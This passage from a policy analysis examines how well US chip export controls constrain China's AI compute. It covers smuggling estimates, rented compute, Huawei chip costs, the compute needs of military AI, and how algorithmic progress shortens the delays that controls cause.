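|---|---|---|
| Larger Cray, India | 3 years | Higher peak speed, but worse for existing weather programs and dependent on foreign chips |
| Cryogenic engine, India | 20 years | About equal to the Russian engine |
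| IBM mainframes, Soviet bloc | 7–8 years for each generation | Similar designs, but fewer and less reliable machines |
| Supercomputers, Soviet Union | None by early 1985, nine years after the first Cray | The best machines were at least 20 times slower |

Substitution is quickest when the state only has to assemble parts that remain on sale. After the United States refused to sell Turkey armed drones, Turkey built its own, using foreign engines and cameras in early versions. Lewis considers them cheaper than American models and perhaps better. Substitution is slowest when engineers have to learn by building and testing, as with the cryogenic engine. Lewis, who is critical of most controls, grants that controls on military jet engines have had some success because they cover the know-how.

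India could eventually close the gap because a rocket engine good enough in 1994 was still useful in 2014. Soviet computer makers, by contrast, were trying to match products that kept improving, and they faced a seven-year delay with every generation. A vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences admitted that even a fivefold increase in Soviet electronics capacity by 1995 would only have kept the lag from growing, Tech Monitor reported.

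How much a technological lag matters to a state depends on what it wants the technology for. Seven-year-old computers would ruin a company competing on the world market, but they were good enough to guide a Soviet missile. The Soviet armed forces also got first choice of the few computers that worked well.

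## What chip controls have cost China

Chinese developers use many kinds of chips, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 each count as about 2.5 H100e. The unit measures only arithmetic speed, though memory, networking and software also affect what a developer gets for its money.

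### Chinese and American compute

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of China's total compute. One analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western capacity, and got about 2.7 million H100 equivalents. The other estimated how much compute China's AI workloads would need, and got 2.8 million. The analysts did not share their numbers beforehand, but the second acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

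*Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI, implies that China had computing power equivalent to about 1.9 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, excluding rented capacity, out of a world total of about 22 million. If American companies owned two-thirds to three-quarters of that total, they had about eight times as much as China.

The gap in new chips is much wider. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips, equal to 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei's chips would therefore provide less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia's. This comparison leaves out smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba, but it also leaves out Nvidia's American competitors. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts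 the American advantage in compute produced in 2026 at 21 to 49 times, assuming no chips are exported or smuggled to China.

The largest single sites show a similar difference. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia to measure the cooling units on each building and work out how much power the computers inside could use. Moving fans and water vapor indicated which buildings were running, and Huawei's sales at the time suggested which chips were in them. They estimated the campus's capacity at 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Their 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. They found only two other Chinese sites that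 are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

### Why Chinese chips do less for the money

Export controls keep SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from buying the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chip. Largely for this reason, Huawei's new Ascend 950DT does about half as many 8-bit calculations a second as Nvidia's H100, which is four years older.

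Manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work, is also a problem. If defects fall at random on the silicon, the yield is

e^(−*area* × *defects per unit of area*).

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two pieces of silicon of about 6.65 square centimeters each. If there were 0.3 defects per square centimeter, a rate invented for illustration, 14 percent of these pieces would work. Huawei reduced them to about 4 square centimeters in the Ascend 950, which would raise the working share to 30 percent at the same defect rate. But smaller pieces do less computing, and the 950DT is equivalent to about 0.5 H100s, compared with 0.76 for the 910C.

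Huawei could use the bigger design partly because much of the silicon came from Taiwan. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million pieces from TSMC in violation of the export controls. SemiAnalysis puts Ascend output at 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and says both figures would have been much lower without this supply. China had therefore replaced less of its foreign supply with domestic production than the output suggested.

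Memory is now the tightest limit. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's Huawei Ascend chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, which suits them mainly for reading the prompt, the first stage of answering a question. The remaining 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. If Huawei had to use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

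Weak software takes up engineering time. When DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Training on Chinese chips has since become more common. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a report by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

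Huawei also tries to compensate by connecting more chips, as India did with its PARAM computer. Its newest system links 8,192 Ascend chips, while a standard Nvidia rack links 72 chips. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed, but data for a distant chip in Huawei's system crosses shared connections that may be congested. Programmers must therefore keep most of the traffic between nearby chips.

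All this takes more electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power use of the site's running computers at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. A B200 needs roughly 0.7 kilowatts per H100e, including its share of the server. China can easily supply the power, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe how its boom in electricity generation could help narrow the gap with the US.

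### A rough price for a unit of compute

The table compares the cost of installing one chip and running it for five years.

| | Nvidia B300 in the United States | Ascend 950DT in China |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Rest of server, network, building and cooling | $40,000 | $18,000 |
| Electricity | $6,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $86,000 | $43,000 |
| Capacity | 2.5 H100e | 0.5 H100e |
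| Cost per H100e | $34,400 | $86,000 |

The chip prices are Epoch AI's estimates, since Huawei has not published a price for the 950DT. The other rows are calculated assuming that a B300 uses 2 kilowatts and an Ascend 1.8, that electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States and 6 in China, and that everything around the chip costs $20,000 per kilowatt in the United States and $10,000 in China.

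On these assumptions, the Ascend costs 2.5 times as much per unit of compute. If weaker software also wastes an extra fifth of its capacity, the ratio rises to about 3. Nvidia's chips have a bigger advantage with 4-bit numbers, which some AI work can use. If the work uses them and two-fifths of the Ascend's capacity is wasted, the ratio is about 5.5. A reasonable estimate is therefore that training on Chinese chips costs three times as much as training on American ones, within a range of 2.5 to 5.5.

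A developer that mostly runs finished models may pay a much smaller surcharge than one that trains them. The speed of producing an answer word by word often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it does arithmetic, and on paper the two chips offer about the same memory speed per dollar.

Epoch AI's figures for Horinger provide a partial check on the table. The site cost $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100e, or about $79,000 per H100e before electricity, which is close to the table's $76,000. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Horinger uses older Ascends. Epoch AI's cost estimates also stay near $38 million per megawatt at every stage of construction, so Epoch AI probably derived them from its power estimates rather than from actual spending.

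Smuggled Nvidia chips are cheaper than Ascends per unit of compute. According to Epoch AI, they may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, though individual deals vary. One dealer reportedly sold about $50 million worth of chips for $103 million, and another sold $180 million worth for $230 million. In July 2025, DIGITIMES reported prices of 3 to 3.5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $490,000) for a rack of eight B200s. If the server accounts for $50,000 of the full American cost per chip and everything else costs half as much in China, paying 1.5 to 2 times the American price for the server raises the full cost to only 1.1 to 1.4 times the American level. But buyers get no support from the manufacturer and cannot count on a large or regular supply.

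Prices also hide shortages and subsidies. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can make. A developer may therefore be unable to buy more Ascends even at three times the American cost. Where the state subsidizes a manufacturer, a chip costs China more than the developer pays for it. If an Ascend cost $30,000 to supply, the ratio before software losses would be 3.1 instead of 2.5.

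At three times the American cost, a cluster of 100,000 H100e costs roughly $10 billion over five years instead of $3.4 billion. That is a serious burden for a start-up, but a government that spends well over $200 billion a year on its armed forces can afford it.

### How many restricted chips got through

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. A server uses about 1.3 kilowatts for each H100 and 1.8 for each B200, so this is between 1.2 and 2.1 million H100e, depending on the mix of chips.

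Their public evidence comes from a difference in how Taiwanese and Chinese customs offices record servers. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. When a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. China's figure for servers from Taiwan is 75 times Taiwan's figure for servers to China, so many must arrive through other countries.

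A mismatch in trade statistics does not prove smuggling, because such statistics rarely match and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at the value of shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia, which averages $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, a price typical of AI servers. This is good evidence that many of the shipments contain AI chips, but it doesn't identify which chips, and some may be models that the rules allowed.

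The trade data also cover only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. If all of it were servers with eight B200s, at $400,000 per server, that would be 220,000 chips using about 0.4 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier shipments, other routes and SemiAnalysis's private data. The firm believes re-exports from the United States are the largest source.

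Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a similar comparison for Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Epoch AI's report on smuggling estimates how much compute has been diverted to China in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100e, and assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of the total, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent. The second multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by their likely sales. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, and combining them gives 660,000.

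CNAS (2025) had earlier found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

| Estimate | Period | H100e that reached China illegally |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
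| Nanos and colleagues | Through late 2026 | Roughly 1.2–2.1 million, converted from 1.5 gigawatts |

The first three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk's analyst projected the CNAS figure forward and Epoch AI took its method for counting dealers from CNAS. The SemiAnalysis estimate covers nearly a year more than Epoch AI's, so the two could be compatible if smuggling kept growing.

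The documented trade is much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes, most of them with ties to the government and defense industry, bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips within about six months for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. These totals are tiny, and C4ADS considers them an undercount, but the purchases show that a buyer with a small military project can get restricted chips without paying an extraordinary price.

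### Rented compute and the November rule

Renting was probably the cheapest route for most large Chinese developers, because it was legal and gave them Nvidia's newest chips, but it could be inconvenient. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models there and bring the models back to China.

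ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts the compute China gets by this route at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented capacity makes up 23 percent of China's compute in 2026 and might reach 32 percent in 2027. Together, the figures imply a Chinese total of about 4.3 million H100e in 2026, well above ChinaTalk's estimates. Either China's compute has grown quickly or one of the counts is quite inaccurate.

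The November rule, which requires licenses for data centers that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, had effects within days. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter summary of reporting by The Information. Most of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips had come from data centers outside China. Nanos and colleagues pass on reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data center owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reported that Alibaba had warned the rule could affect its data center plans abroad.

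These are early reactions, and existing data centers have until about mid-February to get licenses. Garcia Herrero suggests watching rental prices for AI chips, Malaysia's server imports, canceled leases and the number of licenses Washington grants to Chinese tenants. Rental prices should be particularly informative, because if Chinese customers leave and nobody replaces them, prices should fall in Southeast Asia and rise inside China.

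If the rule holds, it will probably raise the price of compute in China more than closing any earlier loophole did. Chinese companies rent a million H100e, which is more than Huawei's 2026 output, so they cannot quickly replace it with Ascends. Smuggled chips would cost less than Ascends, but smugglers would have to deliver more in one year than Epoch AI estimates they delivered in total through the end of 2025.

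### How China responded

Chinese companies and ministries have responded with a lot of money. Alibaba's capital spending rose 60 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), mainly because of AI infrastructure. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. That target equals 5 to 10 million H100s, depending on whether the ministry counts 8-bit or 16-bit operations. The upper figure is less than half of what Nvidia will produce in 2026. Only part of the $532 billion is a cost of the controls, because China would have built many data centers anyway.

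Beijing has also turned down American chips it could have bought. In July 2025, Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, but China then restricted imports of it. Parekh, citing The New York Times, writes that Beijing has kept blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy domestic chips. According to Hart, Chinese buyers avoid American chips even where licenses exist. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia said it was halting all sales to China.

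Part of the higher price of compute in China is therefore Beijing's choice. A government mainly concerned with getting compute cheaply would have accepted the H20s. Beijing apparently thinks a domestic industry is worth several years of more expensive compute, which is fairly direct evidence that it is determined in the sense used for nuclear programs.

DeepSeek has moved in the same direction. Hart describes a reported plan to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data center in Inner Mongolia. They would provide about 80,000 H100e, roughly as much as Horinger has now, and would account for half of the 320,000 or so 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. DeepSeek may use them mainly to run finished models, where Ascends compare best with Nvidia's chips, so the plan does not show that DeepSeek can train its best models on them.

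### How far Chinese models trail

Huawei's best chips trail Nvidia's by about four years, but Chinese models trail American ones by much less. In internal discussions in October 2026, DeepSeek researchers estimated that the best Chinese models were about three to six months behind the best American ones, according to Parekh's account of The Information's reporting. They thought the gap could widen to nine months if Chinese companies could no longer use any distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

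The estimate is a private judgment by people who know Chinese models well, not a measurement. The small gap is also weak evidence of how well Chinese companies would do under a complete ban, because they have been training on smuggled and rented Nvidia chips. Moonshot's rented chips, for instance, were vital to training its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026.

Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September, two months before the rule on rented compute. If the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the change comes from the lack of chips and how much from the lack of American model outputs to train on.

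No public report identifies a Chinese AI program, civilian or military, that ended because compute had become too expensive. Moonshot abandoned a rental contract because of a new legal restriction but continued to develop models. DeepSeek gave up on training R2 with Ascend chips but kept working on the model. Huawei postponed its sales abroad because it had too many customers at home. The closest example is a researcher at a large Chinese technology company who told The Information that he and many colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training.

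The lack of reported cancellations is reasonably good evidence that the big commercial developers, which announce their models and compete in public, have not canceled projects. It is much weaker evidence about the armed forces, because outsiders would probably not know if the People's Liberation Army had dropped or shrunk a project to save compute. Some start-ups may also have attempted smaller models than they wanted because of cost, which would not look like a canceled program.

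### Whether the controls backfired

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they had lacked. Before the controls, few Chinese developers had reason to put up with domestic chips, whose software Epoch AI describes as bug-prone and poorly documented. Now they have a reason, and as they use Huawei's Ascend chips, they find faults in the software. Huawei can then fix those faults and learn what to improve in its next chip. Nvidia's software improved in this way. Experts quoted in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the newest restrictions to limit China's access to chips in the short term but add to Beijing's incentive to develop its own.

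Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. Huawei first released its AI chip software in 2018. IFP argues that Beijing would use purchasing rules to keep up demand for domestic chips whatever the United States did. It also argues that Huawei cannot make enough chips for the Chinese market, so American chips would add to China's compute instead of replacing Huawei's.

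The two sides are partly talking about different buyers. The Chinese state's policy of favoring domestic chips predates the controls, but private companies mostly ignored it and bought from Nvidia. The controls limited what those companies could buy, which created a much larger market for Chinese chips. The policy's early start does not entirely settle the matter in the defenders' favor either, because American restrictions on the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019 had already given China a reason to worry about its suppliers.

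Comparing controlled goods with uncontrolled ones would help to separate the two explanations. China has also promoted domestic versions of ordinary chips that foreign companies can still sell there freely. If Chinese companies gained market share in ordinary chips as quickly as in controlled goods, the older industrial policy probably explains most of the growth. If their share rose much faster in AI chips and high-bandwidth memory, starting soon after each new rule, the controls explain more of it. Investment plans from before October 2022 would also show how much Huawei, SMIC and the memory makers already intended to expand.

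When Washington relaxed its rules in 2025, Beijing refused the H20. This supports defenders of the controls, since cheaper American chips did not lead Beijing to give up on domestic ones. But critics can say that three years of controls had already convinced Beijing that American supplies were unreliable. What companies buy when the government leaves them free to choose is a better test. Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia when they can get it, which suggests that the market for Ascend chips depends heavily on either American controls or Beijing's orders. The finding does not show which matters more.

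Whatever its cause, the growth of Chinese chipmaking has not yet made up for the lost imports. Even if every Ascend produced in 2026 existed only because of the controls, China could have gotten the same amount of compute by buying just 4 percent of Nvidia's output, and it would surely have bought more. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

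The critics' case is stronger for the 2030s. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, at least 13 times its 2026 output. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. But it might be plenty for a military program, and a foreign government would find it much harder to cut off.

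## How much compute military AI needs

Whether a compute control can hold back a military project depends on the task and on whether the hard part is training a model or running it.

Two rules of thumb give rough amounts. A language model consists of numbers called parameters, and it handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The arithmetic operations needed are about

training = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

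running = 2 × parameters × tokens read or written.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, it does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about 20 years to do that many. But two H100s can run a trained model with 70 billion parameters.

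### Which uses need the most compute

The amounts in this table come from simple invented workloads, except for weapons research, where the figure comes from an actual contract.

| Use | What limits it | Rough amount of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Target recognition on drones | Running, on a small chip aboard | Under 1 percent of an H100 per drone |
| Intelligence analysis | Running | Four H100s for a million short documents a day |
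| Planning | Training, if the software learns in simulations | From one server to a large cluster |
| Cyber operations | Quality of the model, then running | Depends on the number of agents |
| Weapons research | Running simulations | 24 older chips for one institute |
| Large numbers of agents | Running | 80,000 chips for a million agents |

A drone's recognition software might need 10¹¹ operations to process one image. Training takes about three times as many operations per image, so going through a million labeled images 100 times takes 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 can do in less than a day. Processing 30 images a second in flight takes 3 trillion operations a second, and the American rules on AI chips do not cover chips this slow. Engineers have more trouble collecting good images of enemy equipment and fitting the chip within the drone's weight and power limits than getting enough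 compute.

An intelligence agency using a model with 70 billion parameters to read a million documents of 1,000 tokens each would need 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, which four H100s can perform in a day. Writing long answers takes more chips, because the model produces them one token at a time and the chip must keep fetching the parameters from memory. Even so, the agency could do a great deal of analysis with a few hundred chips.

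The cost of planning software is harder to estimate. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants such software partly to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The PLA has requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles and, separately, software that supports reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. A program that learns this way may have to play through the same battle millions of times, so the cost of training depends mostly on how detailed the simulation is. Once trained, the software may run on a single server.

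Compute may not be the first obstacle in cyber operations. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argued that the main remaining difficulty in building autonomous cyber agents was getting existing tools to work together reliably. A better model should still help, and a state needs more chips to run many agents for long periods.

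Weapons research often uses AI chips for ordinary engineering simulations that don't involve training a model. These simulations can run on older chips, and the main drawback of a slower computer is a longer wait. Biological weapons research would also need laboratories, materials and skilled people, so compute would be only one of its limits.

Agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) could need the most compute. If a server with eight chips can run 100 agents at once, a thousand agents need 80 chips and a million need 80,000, about the capacity of Huawei's whole Horinger campus. A control that triples the cost of compute triples the cost of each hour they run. Smugglers cannot deliver chips in very large numbers, which also matters more for agents than for uses that need fewer chips.

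In its November rule, BIS wrote that it wanted to keep overseas data centers from supplying enough compute for "training or running" advanced models that could support military and intelligence work. But the rule applies only above roughly 760 H200s, and that many chips is more than enough for most of the uses in the table.

### What the Chinese military buys

The PLA publishes many of its requests for bids. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 related to AI from 2023 and 2024. Most had fairly small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

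The requests for chips are also modest. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA laboratory that wanted 16 H100s in May 2025 to help simulate, using DeepSeek and Qwen models, how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. Another PLA unit wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer with Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. If those are ordinary processor cores, that equals about 1,100 cores running for a year. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed chips between 2023 and 2026, although many PLA documents also require domestic technology.

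*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) uses more than 3,800 Chinese procurement records to trace purchases through 374 companies. It concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop the military from getting the chips. Some sellers hid American chips inside servers described as domestic. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, which draws on the same research, PLA units and academies asked for specific models 540 times from 2019 to 2025. Nearly half of the requests were for the A100 or the A800, a version of the A100 made for China. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, so much of this work evidently did not need the latest chips.

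Reuters also found records of completed purchases, which are stronger evidence than requests that the chips were delivered. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) carries the Reuters report on Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles. The university's management school bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan, or about $66,000 each. That is roughly twice the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give for an H100, though the H200 is newer and has more memory.

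Renting was much cheaper. In January the university's cybersecurity school signed two contracts, each for seven months' access to a server with eight H200s. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, roughly the price of buying one H200. The contracts covered reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further for a particular job. At 40 percent of its peak speed, one of these servers could do about 6 × 10²² operations in seven months, roughly a seventieth of the number needed to train DeepSeek-R1. That is ample for fine-tuning but far too little to train a leading model from scratch. In April another of the university's institutes paid 375,000 yuan, about $55,000, for access to at least 24 A100s for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations.

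The PLA mostly gets its language models from companies. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an account of a report by two US House committees, describes an October 2024 notice for running models from the Chinese company Zhipu on a military office network. In January 2026 the PLA wanted servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) adds that the military has explored using several Chinese models on isolated networks for software development and AI agents.

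These records show the PLA running and adapting models, but they are a poor guide to its largest projects. The PLA does not publish classified requests, and its contractors may already own the chips they need. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* finds that 11 of the 15 organizations that won the most AI-related military contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defense sector. If one of them trained a large model in its own data center, the PLA's requests for chips would not reveal it.

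McFaul and Bresnick argue that compute controls still hold the PLA back by slowing the civilian companies whose models it relies on. This is persuasive for the PLA's future models, but the controls cannot take away the models it already has. Most of the projects in the records also need so few chips that a higher price would hardly matter.

### How long a price rise delays a fixed capability

Better methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires, much as the centrifuge reduced the cost of enriching uranium. Suppose a control multiplies the cost of compute by *k*, and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, the capability costs *k* / *g*ᵗ times its old price. It is back within the old budget when that equals 1, which gives

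delay = ln *k* / ln *g* years.

The usual figure for *g* is about 6. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the scores of 179 models on 38 tests to place all the models on one scale of capability. They then fitted the equation

capability = *a* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *b* measures the quality of the methods. To find *a*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

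This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three families of Meta's models. Two give values of 4 and 5, and the third gives 20. The full range is 1 (no improvement) to 50. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about 3.

The table shows the delay in months. Training on Chinese chips costs roughly 3 times as much as training on American ones, or 5.5 times as much at the top of the range. The multiple of 10 represents a much tighter control.

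| Efficiency gain per year (*g*) | Cost × 3 | Cost × 5.5 | Cost × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 21 | 32 | 43 |
| 3 | 12 | 19 | 25 |
| 6 | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| 20 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

If *g* is 6, the central estimate, even a tenfold price rise delays a state by only 15 months. At that rate, matching DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, would take about a thirtieth as much compute in December 2026. Sixteen H100s would need about 20 years to train R1 itself, but could train the equally capable later model in about eight months. If *g* is 3, the later model would take them almost two and a half years.

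The formula assumes that the state keeps its budget fixed instead of paying the higher price. It also leaves out improvements in chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts these at about 1.3 times more compute per dollar each year, which would shorten the 15 months to between 13 and 14 months if the state can buy the improved chips.

More importantly, the formula assumes that the state has access to the same methods as everyone else. AI companies once published much of their research but now keep many of their best methods secret. If those methods reach a state a year late, it waits a year longer than the leading companies, even without chip controls. Some methods may also need data that the state cannot get. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from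 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

If the two gains multiply, they come to a factor of 44 in six years, or about 1.9 a year, the top row of the table. The rate may be this far below 6 partly because Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A state that can afford only small runs would then gain less from each new method, so the control would delay it for longer than the formula suggests with *g* = 6.

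### Why a state can stay behind a moving frontier

The delay is different if a state wants to match the best models in the world, because those models improve while it is catching up. In Ho and colleagues' equation, a state that has the same methods as the leader but *k* times less compute is behind by

*a* × ln *k*.

The quality of the methods, *b*, cancels out. Better algorithms help both sides equally, so this gap lasts as long as the leader has *k* times as much compute.

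The gap can also be expressed in time. Ho and colleagues find that the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With *k* = 10 the gap is 0.39 units, so the state trails by about eight months, and with *k* = 3 by about four. These lags are shorter than the delays in the table because they assume the state's compute grows each year as fast as the leading companies' does. Even with that growth, the lag stays the same from year to year.

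If only the leader's compute grows, the lag increases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. A state that started with a tenth of the leader's compute and added none would have a fiftieth after one year, and its lag would grow from eight months to about 14.

American companies had about eight times as much compute as China at the end of 2025. As a rough check on the equation, that ratio gives a lag of seven to eight months, somewhat more than the three to six that DeepSeek's researchers estimated. The estimates may differ because American companies divide their compute among competing models and more than a billion users, and because Chinese companies have trained their models partly on answers from American ones. The comparison also treats a country's total compute as if it all went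 into one model.

The right calculation depends on the military use. A model that can translate intercepted messages or recognize a particular tank does not become useless when someone else builds a better one, so the first formula applies. In cyber operations, the defenders have AI too, and an attacker with last year's model may achieve little. The number of agents a state can run also matters relative to its opponent's, since an opponent with ten times the compute can run ten times as many. Controls can therefore preserve an advantage in these contests for years, even though they delay any particular capability by only months.

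### Frontier models under 10²⁶ operations

New figures from the American company Anthropic suggest that leading models need less training compute than outsiders had thought. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability gains in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

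A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 H100s for three months. The run would cost roughly $55 million at the American cost per H100 equivalent, and about $165 million at three times that cost. Almost any government with a serious AI program could pay the difference. China would need to set aside less than 2 percent of the compute it had at the end of 2025.

The November rule would still hinder such a run in a rented data center. The run would take more than ten years on just under 760 H200s, although training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take only about five months.

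In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the figures "really bad news" for plans to slow the spread of AI by monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest ones may have taken more compute. He guessed that Claude Fable 5, released in June, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods could reduce this to about 10²⁶.

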